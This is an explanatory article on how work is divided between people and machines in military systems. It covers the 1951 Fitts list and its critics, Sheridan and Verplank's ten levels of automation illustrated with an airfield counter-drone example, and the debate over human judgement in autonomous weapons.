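# Dividing work between people and machines in military autonomy: the Fitts list, levels of automation and their critics

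## What function allocation is and why armed forces needed it

Function allocation is the part of system design in which designers decide which tasks a person performs, which a machine performs and which the two perform together. It belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. Much of the early research took place in military laboratories or on military contracts. Designers of cockpits, air-defence missiles, undersea vehicles and bomb-disposal robots all face the same question of how to divide the work.

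A team finds a suspicious package beside a road and sends a small tracked robot towards it from a safe distance. Someone or something then has to steer round the potholes, keep the radio link working, point the camera, notice a wire, recognise what it belongs to and judge whether the package is a bomb. The work also includes choosing a way to disable it, positioning the arm, firing the disabling charge, checking the result, watching for a second device and deciding when people may walk back up the road. Each of these is a function, a piece of work the system must get done, whether a person or a machine does it. With a simple robot, the operator does nearly all of them through a screen and a joystick. A more elaborate robot might drive itself to a point the operator marks on a map. The functions are the same in both cases, but their allocation between operator and machine differs.

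Mine clearance at sea is a real example of this division. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives the US Department of Defense independent advice, described a method in which an autonomous underwater vehicle searched for mines and detected them. People still handled disposal, remotely operating another vehicle from a ship in the minefield, where they were in some danger.

### The basic terms

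Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, defines function allocation as the design decisions that determine which functions humans perform and which machines do. Allocation can also happen during the work. Pilots usually control both course and altitude at take-off, often hand both to the automation in the cruise, and may take either back during descent. Similarly, the operator of a bomb-disposal robot might let it drive along an open road and take the joystick for the last few metres.

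Automation is a machine performing a function, as when a robot arm folds itself into its travelling position at the push of a button. Autonomy is a machine performing a function within set bounds without a person directing each step. A robot has a small amount of autonomy if it can respond to losing its radio signal by driving back along its own track until the signal returns.

Official definitions of autonomy have shifted. In 2012 the Defense Science Board used the term for the automation of a particular function within programmed limits, and stressed that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Defense Science Boards Urges Greater Autonomy for Military Unmanned Systems* (2012). The board's 2016 study, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pentagon plans autonomous systems*, required an autonomous system to be able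 to compose courses of action and select among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The robot that backs up along its track meets the 2012 definition but probably not the 2016 one, since it has a single programmed response and nothing to select from. The older meaning is more useful for function allocation because it applies to one function at a time. Another passage of the 2016 study, reported in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), comes close to that view by describing autonomy as the result of delegating a decision.

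In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors a computer as it runs the process, and intervenes from time to time. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan find it across military work, including mission planning, intelligence, aircraft and unmanned vehicles. Two of their examples are the Tomahawk cruise missile and the Patriot air-defence missile, whose operators do less manual control and more planning and deciding than before.

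A supervisor needs situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An air-defence operator has all three parts if they see a new track on the screen, understand that it is a friendly aircraft returning home, and expect it to pass over the battery in two minutes. An operator who sees the track but mistakes it for a missile has only the first part.

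Three phrases describe how much say a person keeps over an action. A person in the loop must approve each one. A person on the loop can watch and stop it. A person out of the loop has no part once the system is started, like a crew that has laid a sea mine and sailed away. Patriot has a mode for each of the first two. In the semi-automatic mode an operator must approve a launch, and in the automatic mode the operator has a limited time to veto the computer's decision. Cummings and colleagues put that time at about 15 seconds and judge it too short to sort out false targets or to settle whether an aircraft is friendly, so a person on the loop can have little control in practice.

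### From cockpit levers to undersea arms

Psychologists came to the subject through wartime equipment that trained crews kept misusing. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), a history that one of the field's early members wrote largely from memory, begins in 1939. That year, a Cambridge unit under Sir Frederic Bartlett started work on aviation and armoured-force equipment, and the US National Research Council established a committee on aviation psychology.

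Roscoe's best example dates from 1943. Pilots and copilots of three types of American aircraft frequently retracted the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, saw that the two controls were side by side and in most cases looked almost identical. Copilots never made the mistake on the C-47 transport, where the controls were apart and worked differently. Attaching a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the end of the flap control stopped the mistakes.

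That case concerned the shape of a lever, not whether a person or a machine should operate it. But Chapanis had shown that an apparent pilot error was an error of cockpit design, and a designer who accepts this will almost inevitably ask next whether the pilot should be doing the task at all.

Radar made the question more pressing because it created jobs that consisted largely of watching a screen. Norman Mackworth studied human vigilance at the Cambridge unit. In August 1945 the US Army Air Forces set up a Psychology Branch at Wright Field under Lieutenant Colonel Paul Fitts, with 56 people in its first year. The US Navy had trouble with its airborne combat information centres, which carried out surveillance and later controlled interceptions, and from 1948 it supported a long simulation project on them.

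Fitts later edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), the study that made the division of work between people and machines a research subject in its own right. Ten psychologists wrote it for the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning a future air traffic system. The subject was largely civilian, but two of the ten worked in Air Force laboratories, and the foreword credits military requirements with the growing acceptance that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines". The report argues that a decision to build a piece of equipment depends on first answering the question "What should men do and what should machines do?"

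They set out four possible answers for air traffic control:

- a fully automatic system with no human operators;
- an automatic system with people as monitors, ready to take over in an emergency;
- a semi-automatic system in which people routinely perform certain critical functions, such as judgement and planning;
- control by people, with better displays, computers and communications to help them.

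To help choose among these options, Fitts and colleagues compared the abilities of people and machines in eleven short statements, now known as the Fitts list. They were most doubtful about using people as monitors. A controller who has to take over in an emergency must already understand the current traffic picture and how it looked shortly before. But according to Mackworth's evidence, long periods of inactivity leave people inattentive, bored and sometimes asleep. Fitts and colleagues concluded that monitoring is among the worst kinds of work for someone who has to stay alert. They proposed that machines instead monitor people and block dangerous errors, such as putting two aircraft into the same space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, expected readers to dispute this and wrote in the foreword that research could settle it.

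The Navy faced a different problem in its undersea work. By the 1970s human divers were close to their limits of depth and skill. A teleoperator, a machine with sensors and arms that a person controls from a distance, could go deeper. But its operator had to cope with murky water, delayed signals and arms far clumsier than human hands, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs alone. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the options between direct human control and a robot working alone. The MIT work produced the first ten-level scale of automation. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's research, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was developing its own arm for a free-swimming submersible.

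An experimental arm at the same MIT laboratory illustrates supervisory control. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator first guided the arm to the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The operator then entered a short list of commands: grip with a set force, turn half a circle, pull back a little. If the arm met more than a chosen resistance, the nut was still on the thread, and the program repeated the commands. If it met less, the nut was free, and the program returned control to the operator. The operator could also take over at any point by pulling on the control stick. The person therefore did the finding and planning, while the computer did the repetitive work.

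The Fitts list appeared in 1951. In 1963 Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all. In 1974 a University of Illinois project sponsored by the Air Force led to the idea of changing the allocation during the work. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels followed in 1978, and in 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages. The Defense Science Board published its first study of autonomy in 2012, and slides from the board recommended that the Pentagon abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy. During the 2010s researchers also began to design for interdependence, the ways a person and a machine depend on each other to do joint work.

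### Four reasons to give a function to a machine

An armed force may want a machine to take over a function because the place is dangerous, events move too fast, the radio link may fail, or there are too few operators. The Defense Science Board named the first three in 2016 among the operational problems that autonomy can ease, along with large volumes of data, complex coordination and long endurance. Of the four reasons, only speed plainly depends on the machine doing the work better than a person.

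Armed forces may give a dangerous job to a machine even when a person would do it better. A technician kneeling beside a suspected bomb would probably see more and handle the wires more deftly than any robot arm, but the team sends the robot because losing it is better than losing a person. Someone has to decide how much worse the robot's work can be and still be acceptable.

Machines often respond faster than people. Fitts and colleagues reported that a person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control, even in ideal conditions. They also cited flight tests in which pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start a recovery after being shown their instruments. An autopilot would have responded much sooner. A delay of that size may decide the outcome against an incoming missile. But speed is only one part of doing a function well,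 and a fast response doesn't help if the computer identifies the wrong aircraft.

When the radio link to a robot fails, the operator can contribute nothing, even if they surpass the robot at every function on the list. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand what the robot may do alone: stop, come back, or carry on. A poor link leaves more options. Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, proposed laying a predictive display over the slow video or sonar picture from a submersible. In simulation, this display let operators keep good control in conditions that otherwise made it practically impossible, so steering could stay with the person.

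The shortage of operators is mostly a matter of money and numbers. Inagaki, following a classification that Rouse published in 1991, describes economic allocation, which assigns a function to either a person or a machine, whichever costs less. A person may therefore keep a job that a machine could do if the machine would cost more. Fitts and colleagues had already counted training, maintenance and the length of a working life among the costs of a design, after controllers told them that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job. Endurance also affects ability, since a tired operator performs worse than a fresh one. There is a limit to how much can be saved by giving each operator more to supervise. Cummings and colleagues report an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight in which operators' performance and situation awareness fell significantly with 16 missiles, compared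 with 8 or 12.

The reason for automating a function affects how one should test the design. If the reason is speed, the designer should show that the machine outperforms a person. If the reason is danger or a lost communications link, the designer should show that the machine does the work well enough to be worth sending. Comparing it with a rested expert on the spot is then irrelevant, because the mission would not have one there.

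### Leftover allocation

All of this assumes that somebody decides how to divide the work. Often engineers automate whatever the technology permits and leave the rest to the operator. Inagaki, again following Rouse, calls this leftover allocation and lists it among the traditional strategies, though a project can follow it without anyone having chosen it.

Suppose the builders of the bomb-disposal robot install good software for driving and for keeping the camera steady. The operator is left with recognising odd objects, freeing the robot when it sticks, noticing when the software has failed, and watching for a second device. No one has asked whether one person can do all of this at once, or whether someone who has not driven for twenty minutes will know where the robot is when the driving software stops working. Part of the remaining work is monitoring, which the 1951 report said people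 do badly.

Inagaki objects that the method takes no account of human characteristics, so operators may find the result hard to understand. He imagines one asking, "Am I supposed to be responsible for this function, or is the automation?" Near a bomb, that confusion can mean that a check is missed because the operator relies on the software to do it and the software relies on the operator.

*Function allocation in complex systems* argues that allocation should be an explicit stage early in design, in which several groups of stakeholders take part and the choices are set out in terms of risk. For the robot, that would mean asking the disposal teams, before anyone orders the driving software, who should watch for the second device.

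## Comparing people with machines: the Fitts list

The field's oldest method for deliberately allocating functions is to find out whether people or machines do each one better. The Fitts list is the best-known version of this method. De Winter and Dodou (2011) observe in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that almost any study of function allocation starts by discussing the report that contains the list.

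### Who wrote the list, and why

The list is named after Fitts because he edited the report, but he and his colleagues declined to credit individual chapters to any of the ten authors, who included Chapanis. The group started full-scale work in June 1950, visited manufacturers and control centres, and wrote a first draft during ten days in late August. Three major revisions followed, with criticism from more than twenty-five outside experts.

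Fitts and his colleagues were planning research, not designing a system. The Air Navigation Development Board wanted to know which studies of human performance would help it most, and that depended on what people would be doing in future air traffic control. The list takes up less than a page of the 84-page report.

Fitts and his co-authors heavily qualified their list. They wrote that people "appear to surpass present-day machines" in some respects, and that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. They described some of their general statements about human ability as little better than informed opinion. Their first recommended research objective was to determine the relative abilities of people and machines, including how much individuals differ and how to measure human performance so that it can be meaningfully compared with a machine's.

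| Ability | Ahead in 1951 | Reason or example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | People | On a dark night the eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | Owners recognise their own car in any light, from any angle, clean or dusty |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | A machine tries only the solutions its designer planned for |
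| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | People | People connect new facts with what they already know and can recall them years later |
| Reasoning inductively | People | Nobody had built a machine that could form a new principle from a mass of data |
| Exercising judgement | People | A controller meets an unfamiliar emergency by drawing on similar ones |
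| Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Machines | People have a reaction lag even in ideal conditions |
| Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Machines make fewer errors and do not get bored |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Machines | People find it hard to clear old data from their minds |
| Reasoning deductively, including computation | Machines | A machine can examine every deduction from a set of rules, once someone has built the rules in |
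| Doing many different things at once | Machines | A person can work effectively on only one demanding problem at a time |

Fitts and colleagues also thought people might cope better than machines with overload, but this comparison did not make the list. Their evidence was that automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters when informed people believed human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. They called their information on this sketchy and suggested checking the records of telephone systems in wartime and in floods.

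### Putting the list to work

A designer who takes the list literally breaks the work into functions and compares how well people and machines perform each one. The designer then automates the functions that machines perform better and leaves the rest to people.

Suppose a warship is anchored off a busy port at night, with its crew on guard against attack by small boats. Under the 1951 list, sailors would pick up faint contacts, recognise what kind of vessel each one is, judge whether a boat that turns towards the ship means harm, and improvise if it does something no plan covers. Machines would calculate each vessel's course, keep track of thirty vessels at once and point the searchlight.

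The choice of a sailor for detection is already doubtful. The sailor gets the job because human eyes and ears are sensitive, but the same report casts doubt on whether people stay alert during a long, quiet watch. The comparison therefore depends on whether the designer considers the sailor's performance at its best or over the whole night.

The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the work. A designer who treats recognising a vessel as one function will assign it to the sailor, but one who splits it into measuring the boat's length, reading its identification signal and looking up its name in a register will assign most of it to the machine. Hancock and Scallen, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, argued in 1996 that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in the list's terms.

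Designers used the list anyway. A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. De Winter and Dodou count a 1987 US Department of Defense document among the list's variants and extensions, so the comparison had reached official military guidance, although a published table does not show how many weapons programmes followed it.

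### A comparison without a method

About ten years after the list appeared, Swain and Wohl reviewed how far to automate test and checkout equipment. They concluded that no adequate systematic method existed for allocating functions between people and machines, and that a decade of research and practice had brought engineers no closer to one than the 1951 report had. They thought this was probably the central problem in human factors.

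This criticism of the list is correct. Each statement shows whether people or machines are better at something, but not by how much, so the list does not help a designer decide who should perform a function when speed favours the machine and judgement favours the person. The list also omits functions that both perform equally well or that neither performs well, as critics pointed out in the 1980s. Fitts and colleagues had admitted that there were few rules for making such decisions.

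Researchers have since produced many methods, including flow charts, expected-value calculations and models based on queuing theory. De Winter and Dodou found that the more detailed ones tend to apply only to narrow problems. Wu and colleagues, for example, estimated a car driver's workload from the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road, and used the estimate to decide how long to delay messages from the car's systems. De Winter and Dodou question whether the calculations would be valid outside a laboratory. Even if they were, they would not help someone designing the warship's night watch. Swain and Wohl's complaint is now less true of particular problems, but there is still no general method.

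### Jordan's objection to comparing at all

Jordan took up Swain and Wohl's complaint in 1963 and blamed the comparison itself. He accepted that the facts in every version of the list were correct. But he argued that to the extent a person is comparable to a machine, a machine can replace the person, so designers who compare the two will end up designing people out of the system. He preferred to see people and machines as complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the opposite, so a good system uses both.

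Fitts had seen much the same difficulty a year earlier, in 1962. He wrote that if psychologists understand how a person performs a function, engineers can presumably build a device or write a program to do it as well or better. If no machine can match the person, that only shows how much psychologists still have to learn. In the same article he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

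De Winter and Dodou answer that the list doesn't reduce people to machines, because it includes human abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. They also cite the warning in the 1951 report's foreword against relying exclusively on a machine model of human behaviour. This answer would have been more convincing in 1951, because engineers have since trained systems to recognise faces from examples without first working out how people do it. Engineers can therefore give a machine a function even when nobody can explain how a person performs it, which gives Jordan more reason to worry about people being designed out.

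His alternative keeps part of the list's approach, because calling people flexible and machines consistent is a comparison. De Winter and Dodou count Jordan's sentence as a reduced form of the Fitts list. A designer who wants the sailor and the software to make up for each other's weaknesses still has to identify those weaknesses.

### The substitution argument

Dekker and Woods objected in 2002 to a different assumption, that a machine can take over a function without changing the rest of the work. Sarter and colleagues had named this the substitution myth in 1997. In a later book, Dekker wrote that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated ones, rather than replacing a human weakness.

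Suppose software on the warship now tracks the thirty boats. The sailor who has to judge whether one of them is hostile no longer follows their movements and may first look at that boat when an alarm sounds. Judging intent is still the sailor's function, but it has become harder. The sailor also has tasks that were not in the original breakdown, such as setting the alarm's sensitivity and noticing when the software has merged two boats into one.

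The 1951 report describes such a case. Air traffic centres had introduced new flight progress boards, and in most centres the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. Assistants could not help with important parts of the work as they had before, and they learned little of the controller's job. Fitts and colleagues thought the Civil Aeronautics Administration might soon have to open special schools to replace the training that assistants had received on the job with the old boards. They also warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in flying by hand.

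De Winter and Dodou cite the passage about the autopilot, among others, to argue that the report anticipated its critics by decades. They are right, but their argument defends only the report as a whole. A designer who reads just the list's eleven statements will find nothing about lost skills or training.

Dekker and Woods recommended that developers stop asking "who does what" and work out how to make automated systems into team players. Lintern replied that anyone who wants to work with engineers cannot abandon a concrete interest in function allocation. He is right that someone still has to decide whether the warship's software may sound the alarm without human approval. But the substitution argument does establish that a designer cannot check an allocation one function at a time and has to watch people doing the whole job with the machine in place. Researchers later tried to turn the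 idea of teamwork into a procedure called design for interdependence.

### The Un-Fitts list

Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, complained that the Fitts list concentrates on human shortcomings and encourages designers to compensate for them with machines. This criticism is a little unfair, since six of the list's eleven statements describe human strengths. Their replacement, the Un-Fitts list, is more useful than the criticism because it adds an account of what people and machines need from each other.

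In this account, machines have little sensitivity to context. They recognise changes only within their ontology, the set of categories in which they represent the world, and they are not aware that their model of the world is only a model. They therefore need people to keep them suited to the situation and to repair the categories when the world changes. People readily notice anomalies and adapt to them, but they build machines to keep themselves informed and to help correct their perceptions, because much of what they perceive reaches them through instruments.

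Suppose fishermen near the port start using a type of fast boat that the ship's software classes as an attacker. A designer following the Fitts list has already assigned recognition to the person or the machine, whichever does it better, and considers the matter settled. A designer using the Un-Fitts list would also ask who will correct the software's categories and how that person will find out they are wrong.

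It is still a table of traits, though, with people on one side and machines on the other. Woods co-wrote it, yet in the same year he and Dekker rejected as false the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. The entries about machines adapting poorly to change will probably also become outdated, as the 1951 entries did.

### Does survival show that the list is useful?

De Winter and Dodou defend the list by changing what it is for. They treat it as a scientific theory, whose job is to explain and predict how designers divide work between people and machines, and not as a procedure for engineers. They then judge it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for theories:

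- plausibility, meaning that its assumptions are believable;
- explanatory adequacy, meaning that the explanation is reasonable and consistent with what is known;
- interpretability, meaning that people can understand the theory and its parts;
- simplicity, meaning that it captures the matter in the least complex way;
- descriptive adequacy, meaning that it describes the observed facts well;
- generalisability, meaning that it predicts new cases.

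The list does very well on interpretability and simplicity, which probably explains most of why it has lasted so long. An engineer can read it in a minute and remember it for years, but that doesn't make it correct. De Winter and Dodou measure its persistence partly by counting the works that cite it each year, but that count includes works that criticize it. De Winter and Dodou also agree with Hancock that people cite the report far more often than they read it.

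De Winter and Dodou base their case for the Fitts list's plausibility on what they call the most important regularity of automation: if a machine surpasses a person at a function, designers must automate it, and if it doesn't, automating makes no sense. The bomb-disposal robot is an obvious exception, because teams send it to keep people safe and not because it is more skilled. De Winter and Dodou accept that performance need not be the only reason to automate, but for dangerous work it may not even be the main one.

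They support the list's descriptive adequacy by pointing out that in aviation, robotics and driving, machines do mostly routine work while people diagnose, plan and decide, as the list predicts. But leftover allocation predicts the same division, because routine work is the easiest to program, and diagnosis and planning stay with the operator even if nobody has compared people with machines. The pattern therefore cannot show that designers used the list or that the resulting systems work well.

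The argument for generalisability has weakened most with time. De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that perhaps not all eleven statements were still valid, but held that people still did the pattern recognition, inductive reasoning and improvisation in highly automated systems. That claim depended on the technology of the time. The list's survival shows that engineers want a short, clear answer to a hard question, and it is probably still useful as a prompt for a design team's first meeting. Its survival is not evidence that designers who use it build better systems, and de Winter and Dodou, who were testing the list as a theory rather than a tool, do not try to show this.

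### Which statements still hold

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) put the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering master's students, using an electronic voting system, and to 2,948 people in 103 countries, using a crowdsourcing service. For each statement, respondents chose whether people surpass machines or machines surpass people. They put machines ahead in detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities in which the 1951 list put people ahead. They agreed with the list on the other three, which were improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement, and on all five abilities in which it put machines ahead.

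These are beliefs, and respondents may not have had the same abilities in mind as Fitts and colleagues did in 1951. Someone who thinks of a hard disk will say that machines have better long-term memory, but Fitts and colleagues meant recalling the relevant fact at the right moment. De Winter and Hancock also noticed that Fitts and colleagues had anticipated some of the apparent disagreements. They mentioned, for instance, that engineers can build instruments that respond to wavelengths human eyes and ears cannot detect.

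Performance is a better test than opinion, and by that test the human side of the list has shrunk a good deal. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou cited computers that, in certain circumstances, surpassed people at chess, recognising faces, lip-reading and answering general-knowledge questions. Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, wants people to keep control of lethal decisions, but in *We Shot the Wrong People* he describes battlefield sensors as having superhuman resolution. People no longer have a general advantage in detection. Whether they have one in pattern recognition depends on the scene, and Ramos considers that task straightforward for machines against an open sky but not in a ruined street.

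The statement on inductive reasoning is out of date as written. Fitts and colleagues meant forming new principles from masses of data, and said that nobody had built a machine that could do it. Machine learning draws general patterns from data, and de Winter and Dodou count it as induction. People may still reason better in unfamiliar surroundings where there are few examples to learn from, but a designer in 2026 should test this rather than assume it, by comparing the particular system with the people who would otherwise do the job.

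The claim that people improvise better than machines is also in doubt. To show how flexible people are, Fitts and colleagues asked readers to think how many ways there were to write the paragraph they were reading. A language model can now produce such variations on request. This is quite different from improvising on a ship under attack, but machines are no longer limited to the solutions their designers planned.

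The same change also casts doubt on part of the machine side of the list. Machines still have the advantage in speed, force and computation. But Fitts and colleagues trusted machines with routine work because machines responded uniformly, and they assumed that somebody had built in the rules. The designer of a system that has learned from examples has no such written rules to read, and so has to test how the system behaves on new kinds of input.

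### "AI computes; it does not judge"

Military writers defend judgement more firmly than any other human ability. Ramos's argument has the same form as the Fitts list. He compares what people and machines can do and assigns the decision to kill accordingly.

Ramos starts from a mistake he made in August 2009, when his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the machine-gun team to fire, and they engaged the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would welcome one, but he objects to letting the machine make the decision.

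He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. But in a street after fighting, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from context, behaviour and social cues, he says, whereas a computer compares pixels with learned statistical patterns and produces probabilities: "AI computes; it does not judge." He rejects the idea that more data and computing power will close this gap, a view he attributes to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others.

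Ramos improves on the 1951 list in one respect, by allocating the same function differently in different places. A designer who follows him would ask where machines are better at recognising targets, rather than whether they are. His claim about judgement is harder to assess. Fitts and colleagues called judgement a nebulous ability and explained it largely as storing experience and recalling the right piece of it at the right time. By that definition, there is a strong case that machines have some judgement. Ramos includes more in the term, such as understanding what another person intends, but he offers no measured comparison to show that machines cannot reach the same answers by other means. In his own story, a trained commander with good information judged wrongly.

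David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, makes the same kind of comparison and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that such weapons can comply with the law and also improve the ethical use of force if designers build them responsibly and experienced operators who know the law use them. His argument depends heavily on those conditions. He considers efforts to ban or overregulate the weapons counterproductive.

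Reed, a veteran of the wars in Iraq and Ukraine, replies from experience in *Keep the Human in the Loop*. In 2009 he manned a machine gun during a twenty-minute firefight. There was a house full of women and children in his sector, and he never fired. In Ukraine in 2022 he asked permission to drop a grenade on a Russian observation post, and his platoon commander refused because it would only bring revenge. Reed is not sure that a machine would have reached that decision. But he has also watched people choose the other way, and he writes that both restraint and its collapse are human. His experience supports Ramos's view of what people are capable of, but gives reason to doubt that they will do it reliably. A fair comparison would measure the machine against soldiers as they behave after two days of combat, rather than at their best.

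Some opponents of autonomous weapons avoid the comparison. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, opposes the weapons even if they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do, because of the importance of a human capacity to act. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) makes an argument close to that of Dekker and Woods. The commentary responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who holds that talk of weapons "deciding" to kill treats them too much like people. It replies that the concern remains without that language, because a machine is taking over a role that people had understood to rest on human judgement. It argues that this change in how wars are fought needs scrutiny however the machine works inside.

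Ramos also said immediately after the shooting that the decision and the responsibility were his. Responsibility is a reason for having a commander make the decision, separate from accuracy, and none of the eleven statements covers it. Commanders also exercise judgement earlier, when they decide when, where and how to use a weapon, and comparing soldier and machine only at the moment of firing leaves those decisions out. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement and not to fixate on what an operator can or cannot do after activating an autonomous weapon.

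## Levels and stages of automation

A designer who follows the Fitts list gives each function to a person or to a machine, but many functions are shared between the two. MIT's undersea arm, for example, could unscrew a nut by itself, but only after an operator had guided it to the nut and entered the commands. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan recalls that the popular view in the 1970s was that systems were either automated or not. He and Verplank proposed their ten levels of automation in 1978 to counter that view. A level is a position on an ordered scale from full human control of a function to full machine control.

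### Ten levels at an airfield

Suppose an unidentified drone is approaching the runway of a military airfield. It could belong to the enemy, a friendly unit or a hobbyist. The airfield has a radar, several cameras and a jammer that can cut a small drone's radio link. The table applies Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation to the function of responding to the drone.

| Level | Division of the work | At the airfield |
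|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing the action to a machine to carry out | The operator studies the radar picture, thinks of possible responses, chooses jamming and starts the jammer |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The screen lists four: keep watching, send a patrol, jam the drone or close the runway |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and recommends one, which the person may ignore | The same list appears with jamming highlighted |
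| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out | The screen shows only "jam", and the operator starts the jammer or leaves it off |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The jammer is ready and starts when the operator presses "approve" |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time | A countdown runs, and jamming starts at zero unless the operator presses "stop" |
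| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards | The jammer starts at once, and a message then appears on the screen |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The operator learns about the jamming only by opening the log |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program selects the event for reporting | A message appears for some jammed drones and not for others |
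| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The computer also switches the airfield's defence on and off |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded the scale in 2000, and researchers often use their version. In it, the computer narrows the options to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. Two writers who both mention level 3 may therefore mean slightly different arrangements.

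For the use of force, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 the machine acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. If the operator is distracted, confused or away from the desk, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. This is the difference between a person being in the loop, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and on the loop, as in its automatic mode. In software, the change may be as small as a single setting.

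The length of the veto period matters as much as the right to veto. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, but the 2000 version allows only a restricted time. Suppose the airfield's radar picks up the drone 2 kilometres away, flying at 20 metres per second, and jamming must start before it comes within 500 metres. That leaves 75 seconds. If the cameras need 30 seconds to get a usable picture, the operator has 45 seconds to decide. If five drones arrive together and the operator takes them one at a time, that is nine seconds each, so the operator has much less control even though the system is still at level 6.

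The choice between the two levels also partly determines which mistake the system makes when the operator runs out of time. If the system requires approval, any drone the operator has not dealt with keeps flying and an attack may get through, whereas if the operator has only a veto, the computer jams all such drones, including friendly ones.

### What a single number mixes together

The scale combines four questions about an action: who suggests it, who chooses it, who carries it out and who learns about it. Levels 2 to 4 differ mainly in how much the computer suggests. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the choice needs a person's approval. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same thing to the drone, and only the reporting changes. Level 10 adds the question of who decides that there is a job to do.

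The level numbers are hard to compare because the steps between them are unequal. Moving from level 5 to level 6 can determine whether a friendly drone crashes, while moving from level 8 to level 9 changes what appears on a screen. A designer should therefore not average the levels of several functions or treat a system at level 8 as twice as automated as one at level 4.

Systems at the same level can differ in important ways. Suppose one computer jams a drone at once, then tells the operator and provides a button to restore the radio link. Another computer launches a missile at once and then tells the operator. Both are at level 7, but the operator can correct only the first computer's mistake.

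The order of the scale also implies that a person loses control as the machine does more, which is not always true. Software that keeps a drone's camera steady takes over that function completely, yet the operator can point the camera more accurately with it than without it.

The MIT laboratory had another way to describe the division of work, which captures some of what the scale omits. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, as with the steady camera. They trade control when one hands the task to the other, as with the arm that unscrewed the nut. In sharing, the computer can relieve the person of some effort or extend what the person can do. In trading, it can replace the person or stand by as a backup if the person fails. The researchers admitted that they had no quantitative theory for these categories, but found them useful for thinking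 about what a computer should do.

Riley proposed in 1989 that designers describe automation by two separate measures: how much relevant knowledge the machine has and how much authority it has to act (recounted in Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, 2026). People easily confuse the two. A sea mine, for example, has very little knowledge but complete authority once its crew has laid it. A program that recognises hundreds of types of aircraft but can only display their names has a lot of knowledge and no authority.

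Researchers still use the ten levels, which work reasonably well as part of a system's description but badly as the whole description. Monadjemi and colleagues used the version from 2000 to classify data-analysis software in which people and programs can both take the initiative. In their review of 86 papers, the level of automation was only one of seven broad attributes. They used 80 characteristics in all, including the task, the roles of the person and the program, and how researchers had evaluated the software.

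Critics have also complained that the levels give designers no basis for choosing among them. Sheridan accepts this in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* but replies that the 1978 report was never meant to give such guidance. His reply is fair to the original report, but it does not help an engineer decide whether to give the airfield's operator an "approve" button or a "stop" button.

### Four stages, each with its own level

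In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They based these on a simple account of how people handle information, in which a person senses something, works out what it means, decides what to do and does it. Each stage can be automated to a different level.

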